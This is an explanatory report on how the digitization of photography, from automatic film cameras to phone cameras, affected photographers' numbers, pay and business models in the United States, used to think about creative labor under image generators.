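# What the digitization of photography suggests about creative labor under generative AI

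## What changed when photography went digital?

Digital photography records a picture with a light-sensitive chip instead of film. It replaced film in most paid work between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. The switch came midway through a longer series of changes, which began with self-adjusting film cameras in the 1970s and ended with nearly everyone carrying a camera. By then, a sharp, well-exposed photograph cost almost nothing to take and very little to send to a buyer. The occupation survived, and grew in the United States, but photographers came to earn their money differently.

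Since 2022, the cost of pictures has been falling for a second time. Image generators, models that produce a picture from a written description or from other pictures, can now supply images that a client might once have bought from a photographer. This report asks what we can and cannot learn about this change from the earlier fall in cost, when photography went digital. Commentators often compare image generators to early photography, which took sitters from portrait painters in the 1840s and 1850s. Digital photography is more recent and better documented, though the records cover a single occupation, mostly in the United States and Europe.

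### How photographers earned their money on film

*Photographers*, an entry in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational handbook based on 2006 figures, divides the occupation by subject. Portrait photographers, including wedding and school specialists, mostly sold to the people in the picture. Commercial photographers took pictures of products, buildings or models for businesses, and news photographers supplied newspapers and magazines. Smaller groups made scientific pictures or sold prints as art. More than half of the 122,000 jobs were held by self-employed people, so a photographer's income depended heavily on exactly what the customer was buying.

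Wedding, portrait and advertising photographs are commissioned work, made to order for a client. A film-era wedding photographer sold prints as well as time. According to *How were wedding photos delivered before digital, especially for destination weddings?*, from the camera retailer Unique Photo, the photographer printed proofs (small prints of the frames worth keeping) after the event, and the couple looked through them by mail or at the studio. The photographer also kept the copyright, so an extra copy for a relative meant another sale. That income was already declining in 2005. Techdirt's *Another Business Failing To Adjust* (2005) describes couples scanning their prints and making their own copies to avoid the reprint fees.

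Businesses paid photographers for the right to use a picture. AIGA's *Use of Photography* (2009) explains to graphic designers that a professional photographer licenses a picture for particular circumstances and keeps both the picture and the copyright. The fee rises with the rights the client wants, which cover how long, in which countries and in what kind of publication the client can use the picture, and whether competitors may use it too. Two identical days in the studio could therefore bring in very different sums. The client normally also covers the photographer's direct expenses.

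Magazines had their own formula, "day rate against space". The photographer received either a guaranteed day rate or a payment for the pages or cover on which the pictures ran, whichever was more. Joe McNally, who shot often for *Newsweek*, remembers a rate of around $350 a day. Ten days' work with nothing published earned ten day rates plus expenses, while a few hours' work that produced a cover and three double-page spreads earned the whole space payment. In Photo Editor's *Real World Estimates* (2010), a former photo editor at *Men's Journal* describes a one-day fashion shoot that filled eight pages and paid $3,200, or $400 a page.

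The day rate was never meant to be an editorial photographer's whole income. Cameron Davidson, a photographer campaigning for better contracts, argued in Foto8's *More Than Just a Mailing List* in 1999 that editorial photographers stayed in business by licensing their pictures again after a magazine had used them. Davidson also complained that the usual day rate of $350 had not changed since 1981, which means the stagnation began well before digital cameras reached most professionals.

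Relicensing led photographers into stock photography, in which a library or agency licenses existing photographs to many possible buyers. The agency found the buyer and paid the photographer a commission. According to the bureau's 2006-based *Photographers*, agencies required an application and a sizable portfolio to join, and then usually a large number of new pictures every year. The photographer might have no say over price. McNally had none when the agency Getty Images billed *Newsweek* about $1,700 for using one of his stock pictures on a cover in about 2012 and split the money with him.

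Stock agencies sell two main kinds of licence. A rights-managed licence is priced for one particular use, with limits that include size, placement, duration and geographic distribution, according to Getty Images' *License information* (2014). A royalty-free licence allows many uses after a single payment. The name misleads people, so Getty Images' *Content License Agreement* (2026) states that the buyer does pay once. A company that licenses a photograph for a half-page advertisement in one German magazine must pay again to put it on a billboard if the licence is rights-managed, but not if it is royalty-free. Rights-managed licensing lets a seller charge a car maker far more than a parish newsletter for the same image, an ability the seller largely gives up with royalty-free licensing. Getty has since dropped rights-managed licences for what it calls creative images but kept them for editorial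 ones, according to Getty Images' *Help centre*. Online libraries that admitted amateurs sold royalty-free licences at much lower prices, a model known as microstock.

### Automatic exposure and focus, about 1976 to 1985

"Going digital" covers four separate changes, and the earliest took place in cameras that still used film. To expose film correctly, a photographer had to measure the light and then set the shutter speed (how long light enters) and the aperture (how wide the opening is). Canon's AE-1 of April 1976 had a small processor that did part of this work. The photographer chose the shutter speed, and the camera set the aperture. The Science Museum Group's *Canon AE-1 automatic single lens reflex camera, 1977* describes it as the first "computerised" camera. According to Canon's *History Hall*, it was designed so that anyone could take pictures with it. Two years later, Canon's A-1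 added a program mode that set both controls.

Automatic focusing came next. Konica sold the first autofocus camera in 1977, a compact that compared two images and worked out the distance by triangulation. In November 1979, Canon followed with a camera that used an infrared beam to find the distance, even in the dark. Both cameras were for amateurs. The single-lens reflex, the interchangeable-lens type that most professionals carried, got professional-quality autofocus in 1985 with Minolta's α-7000. According to Konica Minolta, from that model on, anyone could take clear pictures with a single-lens reflex.

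Manufacturers have an obvious interest in saying so, but people in the trade had already made much the same observation in a 1981 anniversary bulletin of the American Society of Magazine Photographers (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 2026). Arthur Rothstein, director of photography at *Parade*, thought even professional cameras were foolproof: "Anybody can be a photographer, as far as the mechanics of photography are concerned." Philip Kunhardt, managing editor of *Life*, missed the long apprenticeships in printing and lighting and wondered whether pictures had become too easy to make. The technical writer Lou Jacobs noted that professionals had disdained automation for years and predicted that by 1986 it would be hard to find a new professional 35mm reflex without automatic exposure.

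Metering and focusing had been expert tasks, which supported photographers' pay because few people could do them without training. The society's president, Burt Glinn, did not think losing them would end the profession. He thought it had become easier to take a photograph but no easier to take a good one, and that photographers' main problem was still finding clients and a public who could see the difference. Better cameras do not determine whether buyers can see that difference, or care to.

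### Digital capture with instant review, about 1995 to 2006

Film still protected professionals in one important way, because nobody could see a picture until a laboratory had developed it. For the medium-format film that leading wedding photographers used, Unique Photo puts the cost of film, developing and a proof at a dollar or more per shot. A beginner paid for each mistake and learned of it days later, after the wedding. Studio professionals partly got around this by first shooting Polaroid instant film to check the light and composition, though it added expense and they had to know how to use it. The photographer Phil Marco called it an indispensable tool for that purpose in a Polaroid advertisement in the 1981 bulletin at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library.

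The same bulletin contains an early calculation by David Eisendrath, a specialist in science and technology, that a chip would need about 1.4 million picture elements to match a moderately sharp black-and-white negative, and about 4.1 million for color. He expected the equipment to come, but slowly and at a high price.

Digital photography reached consumers before professionals. Casio's QV-10 went on sale in Japan in March 1995 for 65,000 yen. According to *Case: Casio QV-10* (Aoshima and Fukushima, 1997), it set off the country's digital camera boom, and Casio immediately had to revise its initial target of 3,000 cameras a month. The camera's novelty was a screen on the back, which made it the first electronic still camera that let people take a picture and see it immediately without other equipment, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Casio QV-10*. Digital cameras first outsold film cameras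 in the United States in 2003, by 12.5 million to 12.1 million, according to trade association figures reported by CBS News. By the time of the labor bureau's entry based on 2006 data, most photographers worked digitally.

Instant review removed the test shot as a separate step and made practice nearly free. A novice could take forty versions of a portrait, see which ones failed, change something and try again within a minute. This greatly shortens an apprenticeship, although no one appears to have measured the effect directly.

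Film developing disappeared as well. Film photographers had either sent their rolls to a lab or paid for a darkroom and learned to run it. *The Photography Business*, an exhibition text from the Digital Public Library of America, describes camera stores and photo labs becoming obsolete and darkrooms becoming objects of nostalgia. Photographers took on some of the labs' work themselves. The bureau's *Photographers* entry lists the job's two most common activities as editing on a computer and, for the self-employed, looking for new business. It adds that most photographers spent only a small part of their working time taking pictures.

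### Online distribution, from the mid-1990s

In the slide era, selling a finished photograph was physical work. McNally recalls that on Friday nights in New York, as the newsweeklies closed their issues, picture agents carried plastic sheets of slides the few blocks between *Newsweek* and *Time*, trying to sell the same "exclusive" to both.

News organizations had long wanted a faster way to send pictures. At the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, Canon tested electronic transmission for the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*. The team's car telephone failed during the men's marathon, so they had to send their pictures over a public phone. Two decades later, any photographer with an internet connection could send an edited image anywhere in the world and show a portfolio to strangers on a web page.

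Online distribution therefore made it easier to deliver photographs and find buyers, for amateurs as much as for professionals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected easier access to buyers to favor freelancers, who would sell directly to customers and rely less on stock agencies. In the same *Photographers* entry, it also warned that digital technology was lowering entry barriers, the costs, skills or rules that keep people out of an occupation. The warning has held up better than the expectation about freelancers. The August 2025 edition of *Photographers* lists online stock services among the things that may reduce demand for photographers.

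### Phone cameras, from 2000

The first camera phone appeared in November 2000. Digital cameras had taken a decade to reach sales of 25 million a year, and Vision Systems Design's *Phone cameras to outsell digital still cameras* reported market researchers' forecast that camera phones would reach that level in three years. Touchscreen smartphones followed in 2007 and 2008. Camera makers shipped almost 120 million digital cameras in 2008, but the market then collapsed quickly, as Statista's *Digital Camera Sales Dropped 87% Since 2010* shows.

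Phones combined the three earlier changes in one device that people already carried. They set the exposure and focus, showed the result and sent it. People no longer needed to own a separate camera or think to bring one, which mattered most where being present counted for more than craft. The labor bureau had already noted in its 2006-based entry that newspapers were buying pictures from bystanders. In 2013 the *Chicago Sun-Times* dismissed all 28 of its staff photographers and said that reporters with iPhones would replace them. DPLA includes this episode in its account of the trade.

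### What an image generator does

A camera, however automatic, needs a scene, while the user of an image generator only has to type a description. For a picture of a woman drinking coffee in a sunlit kitchen, a photographer must find the woman, the kitchen and the sunlight, and for an advertisement must also get the woman's signed release, as AIGA reminds designers. Developers train an image generator on a very large collection of captioned pictures, some of them from photographers' own archives. In one widely used design, diffusion, they add random noise to the pictures and train the model to remove it, using the captions as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image remains that fits the user's description. Generated pictures don't record real people or places, which may not matter to a coffee company but would matter to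 a newspaper or a newly married couple.

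## Did photographers lose their jobs and income?

The number of photographers in the United States rose from 150,000 in 2000 to nearly 250,000 in 2016, but their combined earnings did not rise. *Digitization and Its Consequences for Creative-Industry Product and Labor Markets* (Waldfogel 2022) tracks both trends using the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about three million addresses a year and which asks about occupation and income. The other three occupations in the comparison also grew strongly. The number of musicians, for example, rose from 200,000 to almost 280,000.

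Total earnings rose among musicians, among writers, and among actors, producers and directors, but not among photographers. Average earnings after inflation trended downward in all four occupations. If photographers' total earnings stay the same while their number grows by two thirds, their average earnings fall by 40 percent.

Waldfogel expected the number of creative workers to grow, because cheaper tools let people sell creative work with little capital. The effect on earnings was harder to predict, since the market might expand enough to support everyone, or newcomers might push incomes down. To check that the survey could detect this kind of change, he looked for the effect of Uber and Lyft's arrival and found about 300,000 more taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2017 than in 2013. But a second, smaller household survey, the Current Population Survey, showed no growth in creative work, so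 the estimated size of the increase depends heavily on one source.

Waldfogel also examined tax records for businesses without employees, most of which are one self-employed person. In four creative industries combined, the number of these businesses roughly doubled to about a million between 1997 and 2016. Their total earnings rose from about $16 billion to $24 billion, while average earnings per business fell from $30,000 to about $24,000 by 2009 and then stayed there. This fits the general picture of more people earning less each, but it is weak evidence about photographers. Waldfogel chose the four industries for their part in books, music, film and television, and most photography studios are classified under professional services instead. In May 2018, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found only 640 employed photographers in the "independent artists, writers, and performers" industry,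 compared with 29,260 in the group that includes photography studios.

### Why the counts disagree

The same bureau table gives a national total of 49,560 photographers, about a fifth of Waldfogel's figure for two years earlier. The bureau collected its data from employers, so the total excludes self-employed photographers. According to the National Endowment for the Arts' *Artists and Other Cultural Workers* (2019), more than half of photographers were self-employed in 2012–2016, compared with 34 percent of all artists and 9 percent of all workers.

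Household surveys include the self-employed, but their estimates also differ. The Current Population Survey, in which Waldfogel found no growth, covers 60,000 households a month. The National Endowment for the Arts used it to estimate that 214,000 people worked mainly as photographers in 2017 and another 42,000 did so as a second job. The American Community Survey would miss the second group because it records only the job at which a person works the most hours. By 2019, the estimate for main jobs had fallen to 188,000, according to the endowment's *Working Artists in America* (2020). The small sample is a likelier explanation for this drop than a real loss of 26,000 photographers during two years of economic growth.

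Even two counts from the American Community Survey can differ widely. The National Endowment for the Arts' *Who Are the Artists?* (2024) reports 157,000 photographers in 2010 and 192,000 in 2019, well below Waldfogel's nearly 250,000 in 2016. The survey asks for a person's current or most recent job, so someone who has retired from photography can still appear as a photographer. The arts endowment counted only people who were working or looking for work. Waldfogel does not mention such a restriction. If his count had none, it may include people who no longer took pictures for money, which could explain much of the gap.

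Websites that republish census data can add to the confusion. Data USA lists 99,342 photographers for 2014, far fewer than the arts endowment found four years earlier, without explaining the difference.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook counts self-employed photographers as well as employees. It counted 122,000 jobs in 2006. That number rose to 139,500 by 2010, according to the 2012 edition of *Photographers*, and to 148,900 by 2022, according to CareerExplorer, a careers site that uses the bureau's figures. The employer survey shows a decline instead. *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* reported 54,410 photographers, about 10 percent more than the survey found in 2018.

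| Source | Whom it counts | Photographers in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Waldfogel, from the American Community Survey | People whose main occupation is photography, possibly including some who have stopped working | 150,000 in 2000; nearly 250,000 in 2016 |
| National Endowment for the Arts, from the same survey | Only those working or looking for work | 157,000 in 2010; 192,000 in 2019; 200,000 in 2022 |
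| National Endowment for the Arts, from the Current Population Survey | People employed mainly as photographers, from a smaller sample | 214,000 in 2017; 188,000 in 2019 |
| *Photographers* and other handbook figures | Jobs, both employed and self-employed | 122,000 in 2006; 139,500 in 2010; 148,900 in 2022 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, employer survey | Employees only | 54,410 in 2011; 49,560 in 2018 |

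Each count of photographers that includes the self-employed rose over a decade or more, but the size of the increase is much less certain. Waldfogel's figures imply growth of about two thirds in 16 years, the arts endowment's imply 27 percent in 12 years, and the handbook's imply 22 percent in 16 years. Employee jobs declined slowly, so the growth came from self-employment. The self-employed made up 63 percent of the handbook's count in 2010, and their share was 67 percent by 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

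### What happened to employees' pay

Pay for salaried photographers slightly outpaced inflation between 2006 and 2018. The median rose 30 percent, from $26,170 in May 2006, according to the 2006-based *Photographers*, to $34,000 in May 2018, while consumer prices rose about 24 percent. In 2018, the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $19,850 and the best-paid tenth more than $76,360, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

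These figures are compatible with Waldfogel's falling average because they measure something else. The bureau calculates annual pay by multiplying an hourly wage by 2,080 hours, a full-time year. A studio assistant who works 20 hours a week at the median rate therefore counts as earning $34,000 but actually earns half that. Waldfogel used self-reported earnings. The employer survey also excludes the self-employed, who tended to earn less than salaried photographers and had to buy their own equipment, according to the bureau's 2006-based entry. Since employees' hourly pay stayed roughly the same, the fall in average earnings probably came mostly from the self-employed, through lower earnings per hour, fewer hours or both.

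Part-time work is common in photography elsewhere too. Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency, currently counts 14,200 photographers, 47 percent of them part-time, compared with 31 percent of all Australian workers. Full-time photographers earn a median of A$1,840 a week, almost the same as the national median of A$1,852. Averaging full-time and part-time photographers together would make the occupation look much worse paid than it is for those who do it full-time. The Australian figures cover only one point in time, so they do not show whether part-time work increased as photography went digital.

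The rise in employed photographers' median pay during the pandemic may reflect the loss of low-paid jobs rather than raises. The median reached $38,950 in May 2021, 15 percent more than three years before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Over the same period, employment of photographers in the industry group that includes studios fell by a third, from 29,260 to 19,430. Those jobs had paid less than average in 2018.

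### Did the average fall only because newcomers earned little?

The pandemic figures reflect a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a different mix of people rather than a change in anyone's pay. Waldfogel suggested that a composition effect in the opposite direction might explain the long decline in average creative earnings. If many people began selling a few pictures, songs or stories each year, they would lower the average even if established workers earned as much as before.

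To test whether an influx of new workers explained the fall in average earnings, Waldfogel compared earnings at the 90th percentile, the median and the 10th percentile of each occupation. Earnings were stable at the top and in the middle but fell substantially at the bottom, which Waldfogel called "suggestive evidence" for this explanation. But the description covers writers, musicians, actors and photographers together, and photographers were the only group whose total earnings had not risen.

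If newcomers earn something and everyone else earns as much as before, total earnings must rise. They did rise among writers, musicians and actors, so a composition effect could in principle account for the whole fall in their average earnings. It cannot account for the whole fall among photographers, because their total earnings did not rise even though their number grew. If the additional photographers earned anything, the rest together must have earned less than before.

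An example with invented earnings shows how a fall in average income can overstate the loss to established photographers. Suppose 150,000 photographers earn an average of $40,000, or $6 billion in total. If their number grows to 250,000 and the total stays the same, the average falls 40 percent, to $24,000. Because the total is fixed, anything the 100,000 newcomers earn reduces the income of the original 150,000. If the newcomers earn $12,000 each, the original photographers average $32,000, a loss of 20 percent. If the newcomers earn $4,000 each, the original photographers average about $37,300, a loss of 7 percent.

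The size of the loss therefore depends on what the newcomers earned, which no one has measured. They could have earned little, especially if Waldfogel's count includes people who had stopped working. In that case much, but not all, of the drop in the average would be a composition effect.

This result is hard to reconcile with stable median earnings. If 100,000 low earners had joined below the original 150,000, the median would have fallen sharply, because the middle earner among the 250,000 would have ranked only a sixth of the way up the original group. If the median was stable, many newcomers must have had middling or good incomes, and total earnings should have risen. So either photographers' median earnings fell or the highest incomes shrank. Waldfogel plotted earnings on a logarithmic scale, on which a fall of a fifth can be hard to see, and the general statement about four occupations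 may not reflect a decline in one.

The calculation also does not follow individuals, and turnover among photographers is high. The bureau expected an average of 11,100 a year to leave the occupation or the labor market between 2016 and 2026, according to the National Endowment for the Arts. Many of those working in 2000 must have retired or left the occupation by 2016, and the group's lower earnings could reflect younger photographers who never earned as much replacing well-paid veterans. Some photographers may have chosen to work less. The survey's total also excludes second jobs, so customers could have been spending more on photography while people who did it for a living earned no more from it.

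The figures support a loss of earnings that extended beyond the newcomers, in a period when total earnings rose in the other three creative occupations. Lower prices are only one possible cause.

### What the government forecast

The Bureau of Labor Statistics anticipated the technology but had trouble predicting its effect on the number of photographers. In the 2006-based edition of *Photographers*, it expected 10 percent growth, to 135,000 jobs in 2016. Its count had passed that level by 2010, even though the bureau had stopped including second jobs in 2008, which should have lowered the number.

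In the 2012 edition of *Photographers*, the bureau forecast 13 percent growth between 2010 and 2020, to 156,900 jobs. This time it was too optimistic, and there were still only 148,900 jobs in 2022, 7 percent more than in 2010. The pandemic accounts for at least part of the shortfall. When the bureau later forecast 9 percent growth between 2021 and 2031, it attributed some of that growth to recovery from the 2020 recession, according to Truity, a careers site that reprints the handbook's text.

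Between those two forecasts, the bureau had predicted a decline, with 5.6 percent fewer photographers in 2026 than in 2016. *The State of Photography as a Career* (2018), from NANPA, a trade group for nature photographers, quotes the bureau's explanation that cheaper digital cameras and growing numbers of amateurs would reduce the need for professionals. In 2012, the bureau had given the same two reasons for expecting limited growth. These trends did not settle whether the occupation would grow or shrink, because they made some photographers unnecessary while also making it easier to become one.

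The forecasts were more accurate about which kinds of photographers would do well. In 2012, the bureau expected self-employment to grow by 15 percent over the decade and jobs for newspaper photographers to fall by 30 percent. Self-employment did rise. Newspaper, magazine, book and directory publishers employed roughly 4,200 photographers in 2010, based on their 3 percent share in the handbook, and 2,470 in May 2018, according to the employer survey.

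Photography was not unusually difficult to forecast. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, the bureau's projections for 2006 to 2016 correctly predicted whether an occupation would grow or shrink 78 percent of the time. But they were right only 57 percent of the time about which occupations would outgrow the economy, not much better than a coin toss. For 2008 to 2018, the bureau reports 78 percent and 52 percent on the same two measures. The bureau expected the average occupation to grow by 10.4 percent between 2006 and 2016, but it grew by 3.6 percent, largely because of the 2007–2009 recession. The forecast for photographers was almost identical to the predicted average, so it contained little information about photography in particular.

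### The people who developed the film

Digital cameras eliminated jobs on a large scale, but mostly in photo labs, drugstores and film factories. In 2006, 49,000 people in the United States operated photo-processing machines, about 70 percent of them in retail stores, at a median wage of $9.38 an hour. Another 24,000 did more delicate work, such as retouching negatives and restoring faded prints, for $11.19 an hour. These figures come from the 2006-based edition of *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators*, another entry in the bureau's handbook.

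The bureau only gradually realized how quickly this work would disappear. In the 2004 edition of *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators*, it expected "little or no employment growth" as digital photography became commonplace. In the edition that used 2006 as its base year, it predicted that employment would fall 45 percent in ten years, from 73,000 jobs to 40,000. It expected half of the machine operator jobs to disappear, but only 36 percent of jobs for retouchers and other process workers, because some tasks would still require skilled workers.

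Household survey figures match the second forecast almost exactly. The National Endowment for the Arts found that the number of photo-processing workers fell by 33,000 between 2006 and 2017, the same loss that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had predicted for 2016. The bureau's May 2020 employer survey showed far fewer remaining workers, just 8,880. The pandemic had closed many shops that spring, and the survey omits the self-employed, but neither seems enough to explain such a low number in a trade where most people worked for stores and labs.

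According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industries with employment decreases from 2000 to 2024* (2025), one-hour photo shops employed 17,320 people in 2000 and 437 in 2024. Employment fell from 52,455 to 5,176 at other photofinishing laboratories, and from 39,093 to 5,767 at manufacturers of photographic film, paper and related supplies, a category that also includes copier toner. The bureau cautions that it did not design these data for comparison over time, but changes in method could hardly produce declines of 85 to 98 percent.

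Together, these industries lost about 97,000 jobs. Waldfogel's figures show that the country gained a similar number of photographers between 2000 and 2016, although the two counts cover different periods and the industry figures leave out the drugstore employees who ran the machines. The lost jobs were employee positions with a regular wage, and a new machine operator needed as little as a few hours' training. Most of the new photographers, by contrast, worked for themselves and had to find their own customers.

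## Why did earnings per photographer fall while numbers grew?

When demand for an occupation's work falls, pay and employment usually fall together. The number of photographers rose while their average earnings fell, which economists would more readily expect when an occupation becomes easier to enter.

In 1990, a small hotel that needed pictures of its rooms had to hire someone who could balance a bright window against a dark interior on film, without seeing the result. By 2005, a patient beginner with a digital camera could keep trying until the picture looked right, so the hotel's owner could choose among an established studio, a part-timer with a website and the hotel's own receptionist. Even if the studio's pictures were plainly better, it could charge only as much extra as the owner thought the difference was worth.

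Competition of this kind probably began with simple assignments, such as hotel rooms, catalog items and plain portraits. In these, the subject stays still, the photographer can repeat the shot, and much of what clients had paid for was technical control. Competition probably reached weddings later, because the ceremony happens only once, often in a dim church, and the photographer also has to arrange large groups of relatives. This order is an inference from the nature of the work, and fees for each type of assignment in the 1990s and 2000s would confirm or refute it.

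### When automation removes the hard part of a job

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) gives a general account of why pay and employment can move in opposite directions. It treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks, some of which need training and some almost none. Each worker must be able to do every task that machines have not taken over, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter. Pay tends to fall when machines take over the expert tasks, because more people qualify. When machines take over the easy tasks, the remaining job is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay tends to rise.

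Their main example compares two clerical jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018. The number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay after inflation rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, an essay on the same framework, Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that clerks still had to do. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, leaving clerks with complicated reconciliations. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and price calculations, leaving mainly counting and stocking.

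The mathematical version places tasks and workers on a single scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker at 0.6 can do any task up to 0.6 and nothing above it. Machines take over tasks from the bottom of the scale upward. In an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.6, pay rises as the machines approach that level, because they do more of the easier work, which makes each worker more productive. When they reach 0.6, the job no longer requires training, so anyone can enter. Employment jumps and pay drops abruptly. After that, employment slowly declines as workers move to occupations that automation has opened more recently.

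If photography followed this path, the same series of inventions could have helped professionals for years before it hurt them. A sports photographer in 1985 had good reason to welcome autofocus, because beginners shooting on film still couldn't see their mistakes in time to fix them. The screen on the back of a digital camera was a greater threat because it weakened one of the last technical barriers to entry.

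Autor and Thompson tested the framework on 303 American occupations, using government descriptions of their tasks from 1977 and 2018. They scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary, assuming that writers of job descriptions use rare, specialized words mainly when they can't easily avoid them. A rise in an occupation's expertise of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between occupations, went with about 18 percent higher pay. A rise one-tenth as large went with about 5 percent lower employment, relative to other occupations.

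Separately, occupations that gained tasks tended to gain both workers and pay, as they would if demand for their work had increased. A change in the expertise a job requires is more like a change in the supply of workers, because it alters how many people can do the job.

To get closer to cause and effect, the two economists calculated what each occupation would have lost if all its routine tasks had disappeared. A routine task follows explicit rules, such as setting an exposure from a light reading. Pay fell in occupations where the routine tasks had been the harder, more expert part of the job and rose where they had been the easier part. The employment result was less certain, and became clear only after they excluded four occupations that had shrunk sharply, including telephone operators.

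Pay need not fall even when automation takes over an occupation's expert tasks. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe an occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks to automation. If those are the expert tasks, employment rises and wages either hold steady or fall. Workers become more productive, which can offset some or all of the downward pressure that newcomers put on wages.

### How well this fits photographers

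Neither work by Autor and Thompson discusses cameras or reports a separate result for photographers, so applying the framework to photographers is an inference. Photographers appear once, in a list of tasks that occupations had gained by 2018. Their new task is manipulating and enhancing digital images with specialized software, and it scored about 2.5 standard deviations above the average occupation's expertise in 1980. Adding a task like that should raise pay and keep people out of the occupation, the opposite of what happened.

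The score probably overstates how rare the skill had become. It is based on word frequencies in reading material typical of American schools in the 1980s, when "digital" and "software" were much less common words than in 2018. Editing also replaced darkroom work that had required its own training and equipment, and amateurs could practice editing at home without paying for each attempt. Still, high-end retouching is difficult, so digital technology did not only make the job simpler.

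The effect could also have differed between kinds of photography. The same task can be expert work in one job and a minor chore in another. Autor and Thompson give the example of proofreading, which is specialized work for an editorial assistant but not for a professor. Correct exposure may have been most of what a catalog photographer sold. For an advertising photographer, it supported the harder work of lighting a set, directing models and understanding what the client wanted. Automatic cameras could therefore have opened catalog work to newcomers while making advertising photographers more productive.

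Average earnings do not show this division, and they can also fall because the mix of workers changes. Across 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson found signs both of lower pay for established workers and of less expert newcomers pulling down the average, but they could not measure either effect precisely enough to separate the two.

### What lower prices do to earnings

The framework explains why newcomers could enter, but how far earnings fell also depends on how much more photography customers buy when it gets cheaper. Autor and Thompson assume that demand rises enough for an occupation's total revenue to grow when automation makes it more productive, but this was not guaranteed for photographers. If the price of wedding pictures halves, the number of weddings stays the same, though couples may book the photographer for longer. An online shop might go from one picture per product to six.

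Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Total spending is price times quantity. If the elasticity, *e*, is the same at every price, then:

new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − *e*)

Suppose the price of a photograph falls from 100 to 40 while the number of photographers grows from 150,000 to 250,000. The numbers of photographers are roughly Waldfogel's for 2000 and 2016, but the prices are invented, so the results are only illustrative. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, total spending falls to 0.4^0.5, or about 63 percent, of its old level. That spending is split among 1.67 times as many photographers, so the average per photographer falls to about 38 percent of its old level.

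| Elasticity (*e*) | Photographs bought | Total spending | Earnings per photographer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 58% | Down 37% | Down 62% |
| 1 | Up 150% | Unchanged | Down 40% |
| 1.5 | Up 295% | Up 58% | Down 5% |

Even in the last case, where spending grows by more than half, the average photographer earns slightly less despite selling more than twice as many pictures. Average earnings would rise only if the elasticity exceeded about 1.56.

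The calculation treats everything customers spend as photographers' income, which exaggerates the loss if digital cameras also cut photographers' costs. If film and processing took 20 of the old price of 100 and none of the new price of 40, then with an elasticity of 1, the average photographer's income after those costs falls by 25 percent instead of 40. New cameras, computers and software would offset some of that saving. An agency's commission would also leave photographers with less than the customer paid.

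The middle row resembles the American record, in which total earnings stayed flat while the number of photographers grew. The elasticity was not necessarily 1, however, because the population and the economy both grew between 2000 and 2016, and millions of new websites needed pictures, all of which should have raised spending at any given price. Something must have offset that increase. Customers may have responded only weakly to lower prices, or they may have stopped hiring photographers for pictures they could now take themselves. When a hotel's receptionist takes its pictures, the figures don't count the receptionist as a competitor, but the hotel still spends less on photography.

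### What buyers gained

Lower earnings for photographers were partly a gain for their customers. In the middle row of the table, customers get two and a half times as many photographs for the same money. They may also get better ones, for a reason Waldfogel and Luis Aguiar found in a study of recorded music.

Suppose a record company can afford to release only ten of the thirty albums it is offered. If it can predict sales perfectly, it releases the ten that will sell best. If it can't predict sales at all, the twenty albums it rejects are as good on average as the ten it releases, and probably include more hits because there are more of them. When recording and distribution become cheap enough to release all thirty, listeners gain far more in the second case. Most of the additional albums may still fail, but listeners can ignore those.

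Actual markets lie between the two. Waldfogel and Aguiar estimated that listeners' gain from the tripling of new music was about 20 times the result of a standard calculation, which assumes that cheap digital distribution adds only the slowest sellers.

Waldfogel later applied the idea to films, television series and books. He predicted each work's success from facts known before its release, such as its genre and its creators' past work, and assumed that the least promising works would not have existed without digital technology. Those works went on to account for about half of the audience for new television series and about 10 percent for films. For books, he assumed that 1,500 of a year's bestsellers would have appeared anyway, and the rest made up about 10 percent of bestseller sales.

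The estimates are rough because Waldfogel used the number of people who rated a film or television title on IMDb as a stand-in for sales, and he had to estimate how many works would have appeared without the new technology. But the bestseller lists show the basic mechanism. In 2012, more than a tenth of the books on *USA Today*'s weekly lists, and over 40 percent of the romances, had started out self-published.

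He did not test photographs. Stock photography is closest to the cases he studied, because the photographer makes the picture first and many buyers then decide whether to use it. An amateur whom a traditional agency would have rejected might have exactly the picture an advertiser needs. The gain from each discovery is probably smaller than for a hit song, because a buyer looking for a handshake or a sunset can usually find another picture that is nearly as good. The argument is stronger for news pictures, because nobody can predict where a plane will crash and a bystander's photograph may be the only one.

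Customers who commission photographs have to choose a photographer before the pictures exist. A couple can't hire thirty photographers for their wedding and pay only the best one. If they choose a beginner who turns out to be bad, they have no good pictures of the day. Portfolios and reviews reduce that risk, and beginners' low prices help couples who couldn't otherwise afford a photographer. But even when it is cheap to enter the trade, couples can't try many newcomers and discard the failures, as listeners can.

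Couples do benefit from unpredictability in another way. A photographer seldom knows which frame will catch the right expression, and film made each attempt expensive. Digital cameras let the photographer take many more frames and deliver only the best, so the couple gets better pictures even if they never consider hiring an amateur. This does not necessarily raise the photographer's income, since competitors can do the same and someone has to sort through all those frames.

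### Other possible causes

Waldfogel points out that digital technology, unlike Uber in the taxi business, did not reach creative work on a single clear date, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from those of other changes at the time. Other possible explanations are the loss of newspaper advertising, the 2008 recession, online marketing and part-time work.

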